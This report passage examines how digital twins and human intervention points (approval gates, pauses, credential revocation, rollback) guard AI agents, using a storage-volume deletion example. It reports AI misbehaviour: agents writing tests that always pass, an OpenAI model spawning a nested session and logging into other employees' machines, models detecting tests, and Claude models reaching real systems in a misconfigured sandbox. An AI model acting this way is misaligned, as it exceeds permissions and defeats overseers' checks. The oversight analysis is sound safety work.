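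*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes an assistant built for the control room of an electricity transmission operator. Its twin models the Greek transmission network as 35 connection points and 46 lines, using measured operating conditions. When an operator asks what would happen if a certain line failed, the language model chooses one of nine permitted tools and fills in the details, and a conventional solver computes the power flows. The software then counts the voltages that would be more than 5% above or below the nominal value, which is outside the permitted range.

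A layer of ordinary code between the model and the twin enforces four rules. Only permitted tools run, no request exceeds its step limit, certain actions wait for the operator's approval, and every number in the results comes from the solver or from the checked request. Mylonas and colleagues tested this setup on 118 tasks, including attempts to trick the assistant into skipping approval. Their main model, Mistral-Nemo, chose the right tool in 96.5% of the runs that required one and completed 93.7% of all tasks. In a further 1,416 runs across four models, the layer never failed to enforce a rule.

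With no failures in *n* independent trials, the true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 1,416 runs that gives about 0.2%, in line with the paper's 99.8% lower bound on compliance. The runs were not fully independent, however, because each task was repeated and only 87 of the 118 requests had distinct wording. Since fixed code enforces the rules, the perfect score mainly shows that the tasks exposed no bug in that code. The comparison without the layer is more informative, because the same model then carried out all 45 of the runs that required approval without waiting for it. The layer added only 12 to 16 milliseconds to each request.

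However, the actions that needed approval were a line-failure simulation and two forecasts, none of which operated a switch on the grid. The study supports putting approval rules in code outside the model, but it does not test an agent that changes the network.

Auge and colleagues at Cisco and the Swiss telecom company Swisscom apply a twin to changes that do reach production. Their system, Aether, regularly loads data from the live network into a map of its devices, connections and settings. When somebody requests a change, AI agents assess which parts it might affect and write a test plan. A person or a separate program writes the new configuration, and the agents test it on the twin. One of their tools compares the network before and after the change, as the storage replay does with billing, to find destinations that have become unreachable. A person then reviews the results and decides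 whether to deploy.

The evaluation used invented changes and past incidents from a large internet provider. Auge and colleagues report that Aether detected every error, covered 92% to 96% of the diagnostics and took six to seven minutes. The system's own developers made these measurements. The detection figure should also be read with a false-positive rate, because a checker that rejected every change would detect every error too. Six or seven minutes is quick for a planned network change but long for the storage agent, whose whole run took 23 seconds. It is still short compared with the time needed to restore a lost billing volume.

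### Clones of business software

Software companies use replicas mainly to test agents before release. StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* is a set of working clones of Okta (a login service), Jira (a task tracker), Slack and three Google office products. The developers build each clone from the service's published interface and observed quirks, then compare it with the live service until they stop finding differences. The company says it can run thousands of scenarios per hour against the clones, including failures that would be dangerous to provoke in a real account, without usage limits or fees.

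Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, describes a demonstration he saw in October 2025, three months after the three-person team formed. Coding agents had written the clones, largely from public documentation as he understood it, and simulated employees were requesting access to the simulated services. His account is independent evidence that the clones existed and ran. The testing rate and how closely the clones match the original services remain StrongDM's own claims, and its description gives no figure for how often a clone and the original behave differently.

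The team needed the clones because its agents write both the software and the tests, and an agent can pass a test by writing one that always succeeds. StrongDM therefore writes scenarios describing what a user should be able to do, and often stores them outside the code. It measures "satisfaction", the fraction of observed runs that likely satisfy the user, and uses a language model to help judge them. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* accepts StrongDM's argument that cheap code has made such clones affordable, but warns that subtler forms of cheating will be harder to catch. StrongDM recommends spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on model use, which Willison says would make the wider approach far less interesting to him.

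StrongDM compares its clones' behaviour with the live services, but the accounts inside them are invented and no customer's data keeps them current, so they are not digital twins in Kritzinger and Karner's sense, despite the name. A similar clone of the cloud provider's storage service would let the storage company's developers test thousands of times how their agent handles a refused deletion or a dropped connection. But it would accept the deletion of volume 31 without showing a problem, because it would not include this company's billing job.

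### Reviewing an outcome instead of a command

With the replay, the engineer no longer has to judge 40 delete calls. The screen could show something like this, again with invented figures:

```
Proposed: delete 40 volumes in "test"
State copied: 15:00     Replayed: previous 24 hours

                         Without deletions   With deletions
Mount requests                  212                212
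Failed mount requests             0                  1
Unfinished jobs                   0                  1

02:00  nightly-billing   vol-31 not found   job stopped
```

To reject the deletions on the original list, the engineer had to know that billing used volume 31. With this screen, they only need to know that billing must not stop, which is common knowledge at the company. They can also tell the agent to leave out volume 31 and delete the other 39, and the harness can run the shorter list in the twin before the agent deletes anything in production.

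This works only if the figures on the screen come from the twin. If the agent runs the replay and reports on it in its own words, the engineer gets only a model's summary of events. To prevent this, Mylonas and colleagues give each solver result an identifier. The language model may refer to a result only by its identifier, and the software fills in the value, unit and time. If the model writes a number itself, the software withholds the answer and displays the solver's results instead. Without these safeguards, the solver's results supported the numbers in only 39.2% of the model's answers. The model still writes the explanation around the numbers, so an operator can trust the displayed voltage more than the model's interpretation of it.

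Their software also distinguishes a good result from a missing one. If a measurement is absent, the software reports a gap instead of zero. If the solver fails to reach a solution, the software tells the operator that the assessment is unavailable, not that there were no violations. The storage screen needs the same distinction. "Unfinished jobs: 0" is reassuring only if the twin ran the billing job to completion, but the screen would show the same result if the twin had no billing job. So the screen should list the jobs that ran as well as those that failed, and the period the replay covered.

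## When does a replica give the wrong answer?

A replay can finish every job and still be wrong about what would happen in production. The replica may be out of date, or it may leave out something the action affects. Simulated customers may behave more simply than real ones, and the recorded data may not contain the event that would cause the harm.

### Changes since the last copy

Suppose the twin last copied production at 14:00, an engineer switched the billing job to volume 31 at 14:30, and the agent proposes its 40 deletions, including volume 31, at 15:00. Nothing in the twin uses volume 31, so the replay ends with no unfinished jobs and the engineer approves. Billing fails at 2 a.m. Copying production again at 15:00 would help only if the twin then ran tonight's job from its new settings, because yesterday's log still contains a request for the old volume.

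Production can change between the test and the real deletion, however often the software copies it. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) studied 16 infrastructure operations, such as deleting a stored file or restarting a job, in which the data could change after the agent had read it. Among models that never declined to act, 41.7% of decisions were unsafe when the proposals ran without any check. The experimenters built the conflicts into the scenarios, so this figure is not an estimate for real companies.

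The remedy is to check again at the moment the change takes effect. In tests on a working database, 45.5% of writes were unsafe when there was no check. A separate check just before the write did not lower that rate, because the conflicting change arrived between the check and the write. Building the check into the write itself prevented all the unsafe writes it was designed to cover.

A version check refuses the action if the record has changed in any way since the agent read it. It blocked 80% of the cases in which the change was harmless, while a check of the specific conditions that make the action safe blocked none. Version checks also need to use the version number that the harness recorded. When they used the number that the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write, because some models wrote a different number from the one they had seen.

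### Dependencies that nobody modelled

The storage company could make each delete call conditional on no scheduled job using the volume. This works only if the software that checks the condition can read the schedule. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that their declared conditions did not cover, and all five got past the check.

A twin has the same weakness. If billing runs on a server in the company's office and the twin copies only the cloud account, the twin can be right about all 40 volumes and still miss the failure. Xia lists dependence on precise digital representations as a limitation of the Stuttgart framework. Running more checks on the same twin doesn't solve this. *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions* (2026), which tests the sorting and placement of instruments in simulation, warns that several checks may accept the same error if they share biased simulation results,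 and recommends independent physical measurements. For storage, the equivalent would be the cloud provider's own record of who mounted each volume.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much a mismatched environment matters. The researchers removed the last reply from past ChatGPT conversations and had a newer OpenAI model write another. They used these replies to forecast how often the model would misbehave in each of 20 ways, then compared the forecasts with real use. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for using the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

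Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and production rather than to changes in what users asked. They calculate that with a perfect test environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Agents are harder to replicate than chatbots because their results depend on files, accounts and services outside the conversation. Rebuilding all of these may be infeasible, and giving an untested model access to the live ones risks the harm that testing should prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model imitate the tools. At first, a judge model mistook the imitation for the real run 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% once the imitator could consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool replies and read-only versions of network services. That rate is close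 to chance, but a realistic reply can still be false.

### Simulated customers

Developers often test customer-service agents with a language model playing the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The models gave complete information at the start, showed little real uncertainty, and quietly changed approach when the agent made a mistake, whereas people pushed back. This made the tasks easier and inflated the agent's success rate. The best model scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index of resemblance to human users, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably more realistic.

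A company can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from the score. A similar study of retail tasks, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), found that simulated customers made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks but worse on hard ones. The agent's success rate also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

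### Events too rare to appear

If a job mounts a volume once a quarter, a 24-hour replay has about a 1% chance of including the mount. A 92-day replay would include it, but would also include requests from jobs that the company has since retired. No replay contains an event that has never happened, such as the first time the company has to restore its accounts from a backup.

Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of missing it is about 90%, and a 95% chance of seeing it would require about 30 million conversations. They suggest oversampling risky situations and then correcting the estimate. They concede that this would not be enough if the danger came from a new ability that the old conversations did not sufficiently bring out.

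### Small errors over 200 actions

Suppose a replica's result differs materially from production in 0.5% of actions. If the differences are independent, the chance that 200 actions all match is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one difference is about 63%. To reduce that to 5%, the replica could differ materially in only about one action in 3,900.

In practice, differences are seldom independent. A missing billing job, for example, affects every action that touches billing. If the 200 actions fall into 20 groups of ten, and each group is either entirely right or entirely wrong, the chance of any difference drops to about 10%. When a difference does occur, at least ten results are wrong, so the expected number of wrong results is still one.

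An early difference can also cause later ones, because the replica's next prediction then starts from a state that no longer matches production. Copying production again between steps limits this. Some differences are safe, such as when the replica predicts a failure that would not happen in production, so the chance of an accident is lower than the 63% chance of a wrong prediction.

### OpenAI's replay of past failures

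OpenAI used replicas to test its safeguards. After pausing internal use of its long-running model and adding a monitor for whole trajectories, it replayed a small set of internal environments in which the model had previously taken unwanted actions. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of these actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. They included the nested Codex session, the attempt to kill every process, and a case in which the model, after finding a resource gone, began logging into its user's other machines without a good reason. In that case it also tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. A company with customer data on such machines might rate this case as more severe.

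OpenAI gives no figures. It also warns that a rerun may not reproduce the unwanted action, because the model's behaviour is partly random and the environment is imperfectly reconstructed. A rerun without the action provides no evidence about whether the monitor would detect it. If the model misbehaved in 12 of 20 reruns and the monitor caught 9, the detection rate would therefore be 9 out of 12. The test also covered only kinds of failure that OpenAI had already found. OpenAI restored limited access afterwards and reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks since, which is encouraging, but it can only report circumvention that it notices.

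### Agents that recognise a test

Even in an accurate replica, an agent may behave differently if it recognises that it is in one. It may behave well because it expects to be checked, or carelessly because it thinks nothing real is at stake. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The chance that a model rated a random test as more test-like than a random real session was between 0.76 and 0.89, depending on the model, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Within each family of closed models, the newest did best.

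Models can often recognise a test from its format. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of runs from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Exam-style questions were one obvious clue. The rate for their simulations built from real conversations was much closer to 5.38%, so a realistic replica reduces the problem.

Realism has limits when the task itself is suspicious. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated coding environment built at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. On ordinary tasks, the best of the tested models could tell it from real use only 62% of the time. But the models still recognised tasks that gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research. This is awkward for companies, because they most need to rehearse high-stakes actions.

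Later AISI tests found that such suspicion was common in one recent model. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated cybersecurity exercises, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. Anthropic's newer models took fewer unauthorised actions than its earlier Mythos 5 but suspected an alignment test more often. AISI could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

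The evidence that suspicion changes behaviour is weaker. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave models household and laboratory tasks with a hidden hazard, some of them on a simulated robot arm. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. More obvious hazards might have prompted both the suspicion and the caution. Alt found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, the model guessed that the test "probably wants the pour done" and mixed two chemicals that release chlorine gas.

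The storage company can avoid part of this problem because its agent writes the list of deletions while working on production, and the harness then runs the finished list in the replica. Whether the agent recognizes the replica matters more when it chooses each step based on what happens there.

### A test environment with a way out

An agent can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models doing security exercises in an environment built by Irregular, an outside testing company. The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had led to a configuration error that left the machines connected. In six runs, the models gained unauthorised access to real systems at three organisations, and mostly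 treated those systems as part of the exercise.

Anthropic found these runs in July 2026, when it reviewed 141,006 runs after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. The earliest dated from April. Until the review, neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the open connection, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the activity. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It concludes that testers should check every route to the internet before a test, watch the logs in real time, and secure test environments as strictly as any other system in which the models run.

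The storage company could make a similar mistake by leaving the real cloud provider's address in the twin's settings, and the rehearsal would then delete 40 real volumes. Giving the twin credentials that production rejects would prevent this even if the address were wrong. Before each run, the software could also send a harmless request from the twin to production and continue only if the request failed.

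### Checking the replica against production

Replicas can drift from the systems they copy, and the people who build them mainly deal with this by continuing to compare the two. *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (2025) proposes applying existing model validation methods throughout a twin's life to detect when it deviates from the real system. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), written for a twin of UK airspace, distinguishes accuracy, or how closely results match real data, from fidelity, which includes whether all the relevant components are present.

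Each morning, the company could compare the mount requests the twin predicted with those production received. An unexpected request would reveal a missing job, but only after that job had run once. The company could also test how much stale data matters by withholding the latest hour of updates and counting how many results change. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin Under Sensor Drift* (2026) similarly degrades a building's sensor data to measure how far the twin's decisions move from a reference.

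It takes about 600 such comparisons, all independent and without a difference, to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.5%, and about 11,700 to show that it is below one in 3,900. Automating the process is also an unsolved problem. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) calls continual validation essential but finds limited evidence in earlier reviews on how to build it into a running twin. It also notes that a model's measured error may be only weakly related to how well the whole system performs, which makes it hard to decide when a twin is too inaccurate to use.

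*Trans-Domain Digital Twin* (2026) also argues that a twin should report confidence levels and the probability that errors spread between its parts, because otherwise its output can look precise without being reliable. This would help the engineer at the storage screen, but an uncertainty range covers only what the builders modelled, so it wouldn't reflect a billing job that is missing from the twin.

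OpenAI recommends a limited, monitored release after testing, with the ability to pause or roll back, to deal with whatever the replica still misses. This works best against errors that repeat. If the storage company deletes five volumes a day and the agent's whole list is wrong, the company can stop after losing five. But volume 31 is a single error, and one of the eight daily batches would still delete it. The billing run would fail that night, and stopping then would prevent only harmless deletions.

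## Where can a person intervene, and what does each intervention stop?

The engineer could have saved volume 31 at several points before the billing run failed, starting with the choice of permissions before the agent started. As the task goes on, the engineer can see and stop different things, and late interventions leave more to repair.

### Permissions and plans

Whoever sets up the agent decides which tools, credentials and systems it can use. They have to decide by category because the agent has not yet proposed any specific actions. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a research interface from Microsoft for supervising agents that browse the web and write code. Users of the interface can list the websites the agent may visit, and the agent needs their explicit approval to visit any others. The browser and the code run in containers, isolated environments that limit what the agent can reach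 on the user's machine.

Allowing the storage agent to delete volumes only in the test environment would not protect volume 31, which is in that environment. A credential that lets the agent list volumes but not delete them would protect volume 31 from the agent, but a person could still use the list to delete all 40 volumes by hand.

A person can next intervene when the agent proposes a plan. In Microsoft's interface, a plan is a list of steps, each with a title, some details and the name of the agent that will carry it out. The user can edit the plan, ask for another or accept it. The agent may already have searched the web while drafting, but it doesn't start on the steps until the user accepts. To change the plan later, it has to get approval again.

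As with Plan Mode, the engineer would approve the storage plan before the list of volumes exists. They could still add a step, such as "check when a machine last mounted each volume". But a plan is text that a language model interprets, so the agent may not follow an edit. *Magentic-UI* reports a study of 12 users in which four found that the agent followed plans faithfully, while three were disappointed that it had not taken up their changes.

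### Approving or editing one action

An approval gate for a single action shows the person the actual call. *Magentic-UI* decides which calls need approval by labelling each type of action in advance. Uploading a file is "always irreversible" and needs the user's approval. Scrolling a page is "never irreversible" and runs immediately. Clicking a button is "maybe irreversible", so a second language model decides whether to ask the user.

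The gate is therefore only as good as these labels and the second model's judgement. If a developer had labelled volume deletion "maybe irreversible", the second model could easily let it through, because the agent describes the volumes as unused.

Participants disagreed about how often the interface should ask for approval. Six of the 12 thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, and four specifically wanted approval for high-risk actions such as payments. Three found it excessive to have to approve a change of plan they had requested themselves.

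The interface offered only yes or no, and four participants wanted a third option. The storage engineer would want one too, because approving the batch deletes volume 31 and rejecting it leaves 39 useless volumes in place. An engineer who can edit the call can remove volume 31 from the batch and approve the rest.

### How the software holds an action

LangGraph is a framework for building agents from connected pieces of code, called nodes. Its `interrupt()` function pauses a run and waits for outside input. From the description by LangChain, the company behind it, an approval for the storage job would work like this:

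1. Just before the deletions, the node calls `interrupt()` with the information that the engineer needs, here the list of 40 volumes.
2. LangGraph saves the state of the run under an identifier.
3. The company's application displays the list, and the run waits indefinitely.
4. The application sends the engineer's decision back with the same identifier.
5. LangGraph reloads the saved state and gives the decision to the node, which deletes all, some or none of the volumes.

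At the last step, LangGraph restarts the node from its beginning, so any code before the interrupt runs again. If the node emails the team to say that a clean-up is awaiting approval and then calls `interrupt()`, the team gets the email twice. LangChain advises developers to put actions with outside effects after the interrupt, or to make them safe to repeat.

The restart can also attach an approval to the wrong volume, because LangGraph matches answers to questions purely by order when a node contains several interrupts. Suppose the node lists the unmounted volumes, asks about them one at a time, and deletes nothing until it has all the answers. The engineer has approved volumes 1 to 29 and is looking at volume 30 when somebody mounts volume 12. After the engineer approves volume 30, the node restarts and lists the volumes again, this time without volume 12. Every later volume has moved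 up one place, so the thirtieth "yes" now applies to volume 31, which the engineer is never asked about. LangChain warns developers to keep the order constant. Asking once about the whole batch, and then deleting exactly the list the engineer saw, avoids the problem.

LangGraph passes on whatever answer the application sends, unless the developer defines a format and has the software check it. Code that only tests whether the answer is non-empty would treat the word "no" as approval. The answer also won't include the approver's name or the time unless the application adds them, and the company will want both if it later has to find out who approved the deletion of volume 31.

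LangChain recommends rechecking the state of outside systems after a long wait, before acting. Some companies also approve changes in a separate system, such as a ticketing tool. In that case, LangChain advises treating the person's answer only as a sign that they have returned, and checking the ticket to see whether they approved. An edited request needs a new ticket.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, built two kinds of gate into its Bedrock Agents service. The first is user confirmation, which the developer turns on for particular actions. According to AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function*, the user sees the proposed function and its parameters and confirms or denies it, and a denied function does not run. AWS recommends user confirmation as protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads.

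The other gate is return of control. AWS's *Return control to the agent developer by sending elicited information* explains that the service sends the function's name and parameters to the customer's own application, which makes the call and returns the result under the same identifier. The application can show the request to a person, though this isn't automatic, and AWS presents return of control as a way to get human confirmation. Since the application makes the call, the engineer can change the parameters first.

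Return of control would suit the storage company because its application can keep the delete credential, so the agent never holds it. The engineer removes volume 31 from the request, and the application deletes the other 39. The application must then report 39 deletions to the agent, or the agent will continue as if all 40 volumes were deleted.

AWS closed the service to new customers on July 30, 2026, and renamed it Bedrock Agents Classic, though existing agents still run. *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode* lists inline function tools as the equivalent of return of control in AgentCore, AWS's newer product. When the agent calls one of these tools, the harness pauses and hands the call to the customer's code, but the customer still has to build the approval screen.

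### Asking an agent to stop and making it stop

Once the deletions have started, the engineer has to interrupt them. Suppose they notice the problem at 15:00:14, during the 23-second run. The agent has deleted 15 volumes, the sixteenth deletion is in progress, and 24 more have not started, including volume 31.

If the engineer types "stop", the harness adds the word to the conversation, but the model doesn't read it until its next query at 15:00:21.3, when all 40 volumes are gone. If the engineer instead presses a button that stops the harness from sending more calls, volume 31 survives, and the model doesn't have to read or follow an instruction.

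Even when a message arrives in time, the model may not act on it. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool that lets developers pause a team of agents, edit the messages between them and return to an earlier point. New messages join a queue, which the agents process in order. The developers who tested the tool were often unsure whether their edits had any effect. After several failed attempts, one of them told the agents in capital letters not to summarise a whole web page. The paper attributes this partly to language models paying uneven attention to long conversations. Models have improved since early 2025, and ignoring a formatting instruction is less serious than ignoring a stop. But a typed stop also reaches the model as one more message in a long conversation.

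Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, draws a similar distinction for approvals. Under cooperative oversight, a developer configures the agent to ask before acting, so an agent that fails to ask can still act. Under enforced oversight, the check sits between the agent and its tools. Turan, an independent researcher, describes three ways to build this, from weakest to strongest:

- a gateway that is the agent's only route to its tools
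- hooks in the agent's host program that run before each tool call, including calls to built-in tools
- an environment in which the agent has no real access to files, networks or deployment, and a guard program mediates each request

Turan considers only the last one free of bypasses, and acknowledges that the paper's own connection to agents is still cooperative.

Text requests remain useful after an enforced stop. The agent can still report what it was doing and which steps are half finished while its calls are blocked, and the engineer can check this report against the log.

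Sometimes the agent interrupts the person. In Microsoft's interface, the lead agent may ask the user for clarification or help, but its instructions tell it to try the other agents first. *Magentic-UI* acknowledges that its developers settled on this rule through informal use, because they had no clear signal for when the agent should interrupt. Such a rule helps when an agent is stuck, but the storage agent isn't stuck, so it would have no reason to ask.

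### Pausing and taking over

A pause stops the agent before its next step and keeps the session so that the agent can continue later. In Microsoft's interface, the person sees the completed steps and a live view of the agent's browser, and can resume the task by sending a message.

Pausing the agent does not pause anything else, so the billing job still starts at 2 a.m. A pause can also leave work half done, which is sometimes worse than finishing it or never starting. The 15 deleted volumes do no harm. But if an agent has taken a customer's balance out of one account and not yet put it into another, an immediate pause leaves the money in neither. For such work, the harness should let the current group of actions finish before pausing the agent, unless those actions are themselves the danger.

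In a takeover, the person does some of the work. Microsoft's interface gives the user control of the browser as soon as they intervene in it, and reminds them to tell the agent about any changes. The agent needs this information because its plan depends on what it last saw. In the storage case, the engineer might pause the run, move volume 31 to the production environment and let the agent continue. If the harness then sends the 24 remaining calls, one of them will still target volume 31, and the provider may delete it if the agent's credential covers production. The harness should discard the old calls and have the agent list the volumes again.

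### Revoking credentials

The engineer can also leave the agent running and take away its authority to act. Once the cloud provider has cancelled the agent's credential, the provider refuses further requests made with it, whatever the model writes. This works even if the harness has frozen or the agent has started another program that uses the same credential. The engineer will then mostly see refused calls on the dashboard.

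Revoking an agent's credential may not cut off its access immediately. Some services accept a temporary credential until it expires, so one issued for an hour can remain usable for the rest of that hour. An agent may also hold several credentials, including some it found or created during the task.

Revoking a shared credential can cause new damage. If the agent and the billing job use the same account, cutting off the agent will make billing fail that night even though volume 31 is intact. Zhu and Cai list credential brokers among the parts of an operational harness. A broker is a program that keeps the main credentials and can issue a separate, short-lived one for each run, which lets the engineer revoke only the agent's access.

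### What continues after a shutdown

Shutting down the agent ends the model's loop and usually the harness as well, but it doesn't recall anything the harness has already sent. The sixteenth deletion request is on its way to the provider at 15:00:14, and closing the connection may only stop the harness from receiving the reply. The engineer has to check the provider's records to find out whether the volume still exists.

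Queued work is harder to stop. Suppose the agent had sent all 40 deletions as one bulk request, which the provider accepts in a fraction of a second and then processes over several minutes. For the harness, the call is complete once the provider accepts it, so the stop button has no effect on the queued deletions. The engineer has to cancel the job with the provider.

The agent may also have started a script on another machine or scheduled a task for later, and ending the agent's own process stops neither. A sub-agent may also keep running, such as the nested Codex session that OpenAI's model launched. The harness can keep a list of everything it starts so that those can be stopped too. Running everything inside one container or virtual machine and shutting that down is safer, but this misses work on outside systems.

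Restarting an agent can undo the shutdown or repeat an action. Many companies run software that automatically restarts programs after a crash, and it may also restart an agent that someone stopped deliberately. LangChain warns that if a node (a step in the agent's workflow) fails after an action takes effect but before the node finishes, running it again can repeat the action. Repeating a deletion has no further effect because the item is already gone, but repeating a payment sends the money twice. If each payment has a unique identifier, the bank's or supplier's system can reject the duplicate.

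### Rolling back the agent and the environment

Returning an agent to an earlier state is different from restoring the systems it has changed. AGDebugger saves each agent's state before the agents process a new message. A user can return to any of these checkpoints, edit the message and let the agents continue from there. The tool keeps the original conversation and starts a new branch, so the user can compare the two.

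*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* calls these checkpoints "good enough". For an agent that browses the web, a checkpoint holds the page's address and the position on the page, but not the website's own data, which the tool cannot restore. If the engineer returned the storage agent to its state just before the first deletion, the agent's record would again list 40 volumes that no longer exist at the provider.

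To restore the environment, the company needs a snapshot, a copy software makes before the change. Restoring volume 31 from a 15:00 snapshot would lose no data, since nothing writes to the volume between then and the 2 a.m. billing run. For a volume in constant use, a restore would lose everything written after the snapshot. The restored volume may also have a new identifier, and someone would then have to change the billing job's settings to match.

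The company could instead make the volumes unavailable for 30 days and then delete them. The billing job would fail on the first night, and an engineer could make volume 31 available again in minutes. A volume that a job uses once a quarter might still be lost, because the 30 days could pass before the job runs again. The company would also keep paying for the storage during those 30 days.

Some effects have no snapshot to restore, but a person can offset them with a new action, called a compensating action. For example, a shop can refund a charge or cancel an order. The order of these actions matters. If an agent created a customer record and then issued an invoice to that customer, somebody has to cancel the invoice before removing the record. A compensating action can fail, and it doesn't erase what happened in between, so a customer who gets a refund has still seen the charge.

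To recover volume 31 the next morning, the engineer would combine both methods, restoring the volume from its snapshot and running billing again. If the failed run had already charged some customers, the second run would have to skip them.

### Effects that no rollback can reach

*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* gives email as an example of a nearly irreversible action. A company can send a correction, but the recipient may already have read the message and acted on it. If an agent publishes customer records for five minutes, the company can remove the page but not the copies other people made. Changing a leaked password stops further use of it but doesn't affect what someone has already read. A sent payment may come back only if the recipient agrees to return it, and a physical action such as cutting metal can't be undone at all.

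The paper suggests giving agents more freedom over reversible actions and adding checks or stricter limits for irreversible ones. This is sensible, but a fixed label can miss circumstances that affect whether an action is reversible. If there is a snapshot, deleting volume 31 can be undone with almost no harm until 2 a.m. After that, the company can still recover the data, but not the missed billing run. Without a snapshot, the deletion is permanent immediately.

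Zhu and Cai argue that people affected by an agent need their own ways to receive notice, contest what happened and obtain a remedy, because they may neither have given the agent its task nor operated it. The storage company's customers, for example, cannot press a stop button, yet they may be charged twice. Zhu and Cai also find that recovery has often not been tested outside settings that researchers can reset. This gap is serious because an experiment that starts afresh after each run provides little evidence about restoring a live business.

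### Tests of two research interfaces

The 12 participants in the study of Microsoft's interface each spent an hour with it and supervised three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting recipes and comparing ticket prices for an aquarium. They gave it an average of 74.58 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. Nine agreed it was easy to use, but only five said they would like to use it frequently. Several wanted to leave the agent working in the background, and one said that watching it all the time "defeats the whole purpose". Another felt confident running several tasks because so many safeguards seemed to be in place.

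*Magentic-UI* doesn't show whether that confidence is justified. It reports what participants did and thought, but not how many harmful actions they stopped. If people watch less because there is an approval gate, the gate has to catch the errors they would otherwise have noticed.

A second experiment used GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, calculations and file handling. The agent alone completed 30.3% of 162 tasks. It completed 51.9% when it could ask a simulated user for help, though it did so in only 10% of tasks. The simulated user was a language model with a human-written plan for each task. It supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, which may explain some of the gain. The experiment suggests that a little information at the right time can help an agent complete tasks, but it is weak evidence about oversight because the simulated user did not watch for mistakes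 and step in uninvited.

The people who tested AGDebugger all had technical backgrounds and came from one company. Six of them looked for errors in two failed runs, whose logs contained 6,368 and 7,230 words. They had 15 minutes for each run and spent about ten of those reading before they edited anything. Five preferred the full tool to a version without rewinding, but their descriptions of the errors were equally good with both.

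In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, another eight people each had 30 minutes to steer a failed run to the right answer. They rated the ability to rewind at 4.9 out of 5, but only two succeeded. The low success rate is unsurprising because the agents consistently failed on the tasks used. But the participants had the right answer and a list of known errors, which an engineer watching a live agent would lack. Both successful participants edited messages near the start of the run. Two people are too few to establish a rule, but early corrections are plausibly easier because there is less earlier text to contradict them.

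Four of the 12 people who tried Microsoft's interface asked for a way to change a completed step and rerun the task from there. AGDebugger provides this. In the pizza example, it would work until the shop received the order.

### The interventions compared on the storage job

The table applies if the harness sends the deletions one at a time. The five interventions from the text message to the shutdown all happen at 15:00:14.

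| Intervention | Delay it imposes | Harm it prevents | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to list volumes but not delete them | A person has to do the deletions | Any deletion by the agent | That person may delete volume 31 from the same list |
| Plan approval, with a check of mount history added | A few minutes before the run | Deletion of volume 31, if the agent does the check | Loss of volume 31, if the agent skips or misreads it |
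| Approval of the 40 calls, with editing | As long as the engineer takes | Deletion of volume 31, if the engineer removes it | Loss of volume 31, if the engineer approves the full list |
| Text message telling the agent to stop | None | None, because the model reads it too late | Loss of volume 31 |
| Pause enforced by the harness | Until the engineer resumes the run | The last 24 deletions, including volume 31 | The old calls may run when the agent resumes |
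| Takeover | The engineer's working time | The last 24 deletions, if the harness discards the old calls | Any mistakes the engineer makes |
| Revoking the agent's credential | Until somebody issues a new one | All deletions after the revocation takes effect | Loss of volume 31 if that takes more than four seconds, and failures in jobs that share the credential |
| Shutdown | A restart, and a check of what ran | The last 24 deletions | Loss of volume 31, if the provider already has a bulk request |
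| Restoring a snapshot before 2 a.m. | The time to copy the data back | The failed billing run | The cost of keeping snapshots |
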